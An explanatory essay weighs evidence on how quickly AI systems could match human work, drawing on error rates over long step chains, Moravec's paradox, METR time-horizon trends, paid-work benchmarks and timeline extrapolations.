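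Small errors can still ruin a long chain of steps. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues addressed this by asking a small language model for one step at a time and taking repeated votes on each answer. The system completed a disc-moving puzzle that took 1,048,575 moves without an error, although the researchers had told the model which strategy to follow.

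### How many human tasks are like this?

Theory can't tell us how much of people's work is like tracking the cups, because that depends on whether the work is long, whether each step depends on the one before, and whether a single error spoils the rest. Marking 500 exam papers takes a long time, but each paper can be marked separately. Driving is long and each moment follows from the last, but a driver who drifts slightly can see it and correct the steering. Keeping a ledger by hand has all three features, since each balance is calculated from the previous one and a wrong balance makes all the later ones wrong.

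People can't work out the balances in a ledger at a glance either. They write them down, as a language model can, and many now leave the arithmetic to software. A system that isn't allowed to keep intermediate results therefore has a disadvantage that human workers seldom face. Nobody appears to have measured what share of ordinary tasks such a system would fail, or how often those tasks have few enough steps to fit into a single pass.

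## What does this imply for how fast machines could match people?

If people do much of their work without deliberating, machines may need little further progress to match them. But the work that does need deliberation could delay everything else, so the same evidence can also support forecasts that matching people will take longer.

### What evolution found hard

Rodney Brooks argued from the history of life. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, but humans in roughly their present form go back only 2.5 million years, and writing about 5,000. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

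1. Evolution spent nearly all its time on creatures that could sense, move and survive.
2. The longer evolution took over an ability, the harder that ability is to build.
3. Reasoning and language should therefore be fairly simple once a machine can sense and move.

The second premise is weak. Reasoning may have evolved late because it seldom helped animals survive, not because it was a small last step. Machines have also progressed in a different order. Language models learned to write essays and solve mathematics problems before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen. Brooks may have been right that reasoning is the easier part, but machines didn't have to master the harder part first.

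People call this order Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Formal reasoning is hard for people and fairly easy for machines, while seeing and grasping are the reverse. Moravec's explanation uses almost the same premises as Brooks's argument, but people usually cite it as a reason to expect delay.

Erdil (2024) estimates in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ by the age of 30. The largest AI systems already use about as much computation or more, and they learn from far more data than a person sees. If they still do worse at something, the brain must have a better method for it. Erdil expects the brain's best methods to be for evolutionarily old skills that are very important for survival. He therefore expected machines to take over much of mathematics, research and software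 engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

So the paradox is a reason to expect delay only for some work. It fits the rapid progress in software since 2024, but it is also easy to adjust after the fact. For example, communication is also an old skill, so Erdil has to add that it brought little advantage while other members of the species were bad at it. He calls the whole account speculative.

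### A forecast that missed

Herbert Simon expected the same order well before Moravec described it. Simon thought it would be feasible to automate a flexible central nervous system "long before" comparably flexible senses and limbs. In Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, he also forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Dreyfus quotes both views in *What Computers Can't Do*.

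Simon was roughly right about the order in which machines would become able to do different kinds of work, but badly wrong about the date. The twenty years he predicted ended in 1985, shortly before expert systems stalled. Programs had already done some work that seemed to require thought, but that didn't show that the remaining work was similar or that the same methods would do it.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and one of Simon's main critics, also made a forecast that failed. He argued that higher forms of intelligence might depend on having a body, and he thought further progress in speech recognition was unlikely. Machines without bodies now routinely transcribe speech.

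Simon's optimism wasn't typical of the field for long. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* describes Donald Michie's early survey of 63 researchers, whose answers suggest that the field soon moved to something like present-day views. So it is unfair to say that researchers have always predicted success in twenty years.

### A fixed amount of work per word

Some people infer from language models that much of what we call thinking needs little computation. A transformer runs through the same layers for every token, so there must be calculations it can't finish in one pass, such as dividing long enough numbers. Yet these models write stories and working programs. Since such a limited system can do that, these people expect rapid gains from relaxing the limit.

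Division is a poor example because it is in TC⁰, so a fixed number of layers can be enough for it. Writing a story also takes many passes, since the model runs once for each token.

The premise about compute is also only partly true. Each word takes little compute because training took a lot, as it did for DeepMind's chess network. The argument shows that a trained system can think using little compute, but not that building one takes little. Its prediction has still been more accurate than its premises, because models did improve a great deal once developers let them work through more steps.

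### Better experts than people

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, draws on research on human experts, including Klein's model of fire commanders, to divide expertise into recognising patterns and mentally simulating what might happen. People's simulations seem to stop at about three causes and six steps, probably because of limited working memory, whereas computer models already handle thousands of variables. Machines also find patterns that no expert would look for. If expertise consists of these two abilities and machines can improve on both, they should eventually outperform experts.

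Extra intelligence would not help much if the world were too unpredictable. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but doubts that people are close to them. In a forecasting project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead.

This is good evidence that most people could predict better, but weaker evidence that larger simulations are the way to do it. Sotala himself thinks the best forecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others.

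His argument is also mainly about how capable machines could become, and he concludes only that a rise to dominance within days or weeks remains plausible. He points out that learning a skill takes feedback. A machine can play millions of games of chess in a day, but if a result takes five years to arrive, the machine has to wait five years unless it can learn from old records or a good simulation.

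### Producing thoughts and judging them

*≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, an early 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the brain has one component that produces thoughts and another that assesses them, and that language models have only the first. In the author's view, long chains of reasoning need assessment because one bad step ruins everything after it. The author concludes that human-level AI is probably more than ten years away, "Maybe 15 years, I don't know."

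The essay illustrates this with a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. Four cards in a row must each have two neighbours whose numbers match each other, and the other three must not. Hardly anyone could answer at once, but a little trial and error produces 0-1-0-1-0-1-2. In the author's tests, an early GPT-4 guessed, and a later version wrote out steps but usually went wrong. Newer reasoning models checked their conclusions and tried again.

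The author puts these newer models at about four consecutive steps, but admits making up the number. The author also allows that reasoning might be a single trick, in which case models could go from 4 steps to 1,000 in two years.

GPT-5 kept a running total through 1,000 additions later that year, but this doesn't settle the matter, because adding numbers is about the easiest kind of chain. The essay's author considers hard-to-check reasoning more difficult, and inventing a new concept harder still. But the claim that machines need a separate component for judging looks doubtful. Leela's chess network both proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a language model can check its own draft with the same weights that produced it. The author concedes that the two-component model rests on a "shaky foundation".

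### From tasks to projects

*A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* gives a different reason for delay. Its author helped create Writely, which became Google Docs, and later founded Scalyr, which analysed data from large computer systems. Three people built the first version of Writely in about four months, or one person-year, dealing with problems as they came up. Scalyr took roughly 100 person-years, and the author says the habits that worked for Writely would often have got in the way there.

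The argument's first premise is that doing one part of a project changes how people do the rest. A programmer who fixes a fault also learns something about the system, and twenty such lessons may lead to a new design. The second premise is that large projects need skills that small ones don't teach, such as spotting one change that would prevent a category of faults. If both are true, a machine that can do every task separately may still be unable to run the project.

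The first premise is convincing, and it explains why a tea-maker who can pour and stir may still bring four cups for seven guests. The second premise is based mainly on one person's career. The author also thinks software engineering won't be fully automated until machines can lead projects of 100 person-years. That threshold may be too high, since no human engineer does 100 person-years of work alone. A group of systems could divide the work as people do, although they would need to share what they learned.

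### Two calculations with 97%

Brooks and his colleagues claim that 97% of human activity is concept-free, which makes the remaining 3% sound unimportant. Two calculations of its importance give very different results.

Suppose machines take over the work that fills 97% of a person's time, and the person still does the other 3% at the same speed. Each unit of output then takes the person 3% as long, so output per worker rises by at most 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33-fold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It applies when the two kinds of work separate cleanly, the machines' part takes no time, and people can spend the time they save on more of the same work.

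| Share of working time automated | Speed of the automated part | Rise in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Instant | 33-fold |
| 97% | 10 times as fast as before | 7.9-fold |
| 90% | Instant | 10-fold |
| 50% | Instant | 2-fold |
| 35% | Instant | 1.5-fold |

The last row uses an estimate, cited by the research organisation Epoch AI, that people could do about 35% of tasks in the American economy remotely. If those tasks took 35% of working time and machines did them all, output per worker would rise by only about half. The third row shows what happens if people need extra time to understand work they didn't do themselves. If their 3% of working time grows to 10%, the gain falls from 33-fold to 10-fold.

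If a machine does a whole 50-step job alone and gets each step right 97% of the time, the chance that it gets all 50 right is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%. To finish 97% of jobs correctly, it could make only about one mistake in 1,640 steps.

This second model applies when the steps are independent, one mistake spoils the job and nobody corrects it. If the machine fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate rises from 22% to 86%. Success is also higher if mistakes cluster in a few difficult jobs. The first model is usually closer for work that people check as they go, while the second is a better starting point for work that a machine has to finish unsupervised. Success in unsupervised work depends heavily on the machine's ability to recover from mistakes.

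### Rare cases on the road

Self-driving cars show how long the last few per cent can take. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence when he was old enough to drive. The project, which became Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public only in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area, eleven years after it began.

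The main difficulty for self-driving cars was rare situations, not ordinary traffic. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of her because its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks. There are so many kinds of rare situations that a fleet of cars will keep meeting new ones.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. About one person dies for every 80 million miles that people drive in the United States. Even if a company's cars were ten times as dangerous, there would be an 88% chance of no deaths in a million miles of testing.

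But the delay in self-driving cars wasn't permanent. In 2025 Waymo researchers reported that the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than they would expect from human drivers. Rare cases are the strongest reason to expect a delay where a mistake can kill someone or can't be undone. They are a weaker reason when a program can run the code it writes, detect the failure and try again.

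### How long a task can a machine do?

Many recent forecasts use a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks that ranged from a few seconds to many hours. One nine-minute task was to fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one was to make a program for testing trades run much faster. They then had AI systems attempt the tasks and fitted this curve to each system's results:

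*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which it succeeds half the time.

Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, in 2025. Over that period, they doubled about every 207 days. Using a revised set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

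A system with a horizon of 16 hours can't necessarily replace somebody for two days, partly because it will fail half the time on tasks that long. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. Epoch AI extended the curve to 99% success and got a horizon about 100 times shorter, which would turn 16 hours into roughly 10 minutes. We have too little data at such high success rates to trust the exact figure.

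We can also test the model of independent steps by comparing the 50% and 80% horizons. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that if a system has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizon is shorter than that, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and systems fail some of the short ones.

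The result also depends on whom we time. When METR used problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the software's maintainers did. The AI systems did as well as we would expect from the contractors' times. A system with a two-hour horizon may therefore manage only tasks that take an experienced employee a few minutes.

Nearly all the tasks also involve software. Epoch AI notes that a similar measure for chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Kwa and colleagues found that systems did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback. But scores on these tasks rose about as fast as on tidier ones, so the growth rate may apply more widely than the horizon.

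### Results on paid work

Tests on paid work give very different impressions. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations that each took experienced professionals about seven hours on average. Other professionals, who didn't know which work came from a machine, judged Claude Opus 4.1's as good as or better than the human's in about 48% of cases. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

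A month after GDPval appeared, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety tested AI systems on 240 complete freelance projects, including animation, architecture and game design. The best system produced work that a client would probably accept on 2.5% of the projects. The projects were longer than GDPval's tasks, and many required several kinds of files that had to fit together. GDPval's tasks came with the necessary background, which an employee usually has to find out or already know.

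Newer systems are much more capable than those of 2025, so neither result shows how much paid work machines can do now. But we would expect the gap between the two results if a project is more than a set of tasks. Email is a more familiar example. Epoch AI points out that a model can write a decent email in seconds but lacks information about whether the user wants the job on offer, or what two colleagues agreed over lunch.

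### Better answers or more deliberation?

If recent gains came from better direct answers, machines are getting better at the kind of work people do without deliberating. If they came from longer reasoning, much of the progress depends on doing more computation for each answer.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The timing roughly fits the arrival of reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of these, o1, five months later, in September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 without a thinking mode, already had about three times GPT-4's time horizon. So reasoning models probably explain much of the faster progress, but not all of it.

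Around the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested models on mathematics problems that they had to answer with no written reasoning, and estimated how long people would need for each problem. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take people 3.5 minutes, and this 50% horizon had been doubling every nine months. At that rate it grows about sixfold in two years, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. The two measures use different tasks, but they suggest that direct answers account for less than half of recent growth on a logarithmic scale.

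The METR results also support this. In a sample of failures, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 had repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Much of the improvement on long tasks seems to come from noticing a mistake and trying something else, which matters most in the 50-step calculation.

The two sources of progress also reinforce each other. Developers can train the next model on successful reasoning so that it reaches the same answers in fewer steps, which is another example of amortisation. A model may then be able to answer directly, with little compute, questions that required long deliberation a year earlier.

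Even when deliberation is expensive, its cost is a poor reason to expect a long delay before machines match people, if prices keep falling as they have on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In December 2024, o3 scored 76% on these puzzles and needed 172 times as much computation to reach 88%. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for about 52 cents a puzzle.

The cost of checking a machine's work may fall more slowly than the cost of producing it. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and costs $50. A machine attempt costs $5 and succeeds half the time, so the task needs two attempts on average. If a person paid at the same rate can check each attempt in 10 minutes, the total is about $27. If checking takes 40 minutes, the total is about $77, and it is cheaper to have a person do the task.

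### Fast and slow forecasts

Opinion on AI timelines has moved back and forth with the evidence. According to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines*, reasoning models caused great excitement when they arrived, but forecasts lengthened again as 2025 went on. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) attributed most of the chance of fully automating AI research before 2028 to scenarios with a large, trend-breaking advance.

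The dates we get by extrapolating the METR trend depend heavily on how large a project we think machines must handle. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* starts from a two-hour horizon in 2025 and reaches 100 person-years around the beginning of 2035 if horizons double every seven months, or in the early 2030s if they double every four. The table repeats the calculation from a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

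| Work that takes a person | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One year | 7.0 | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 100 years | 13.6 | Autumn 2030 | Early 2034 |

So far the faster rate fits better. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3.6 hours in August 2025, so a horizon of at least 16 hours eight months later implies a doubling time of 3.7 months or less. But the table is for 50% success on software tasks, and most of it is far beyond anything METR has measured. Redwood Research considered it unlikely that systems would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, a four-month doubling time would reach that level in about March 2028, so Redwood's judgement still looks reasonable, though only just.

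In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) objects to any forecast based on AI's present abilities. He cites a 2016 table of AI's abilities that included neither programming nor mathematics. He also criticises a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumed that AI would affect about 20% of tasks and be worth using for 23% of those. Saving about 15% of costs on the resulting 4.6% of tasks would raise output by only 0.7% in ten years. The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast leaves out anything AI learns to do during those ten years.

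Erdil prefers to start from the brain. Evolution found our learning method with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, which he takes as an upper limit for the search. AI developers had used up to about 10³⁰ operations in total, and he expected that to grow 1,000-fold by 2030. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 powers of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, the chance of finding a method as good as ours by 2030 is 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true chance should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse method with more computation.

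The estimate shows that human-level AI by 2030 isn't absurd, but the 20% figure depends on the upper limit and would rise to 30% if we lowered that limit to 10⁴⁰. The estimate also concerns human-level ability in general, including dexterity, which Erdil expects to arrive late, so a machine could do a year of programming without help by 2030 and still be unable to repair a leaking pipe.
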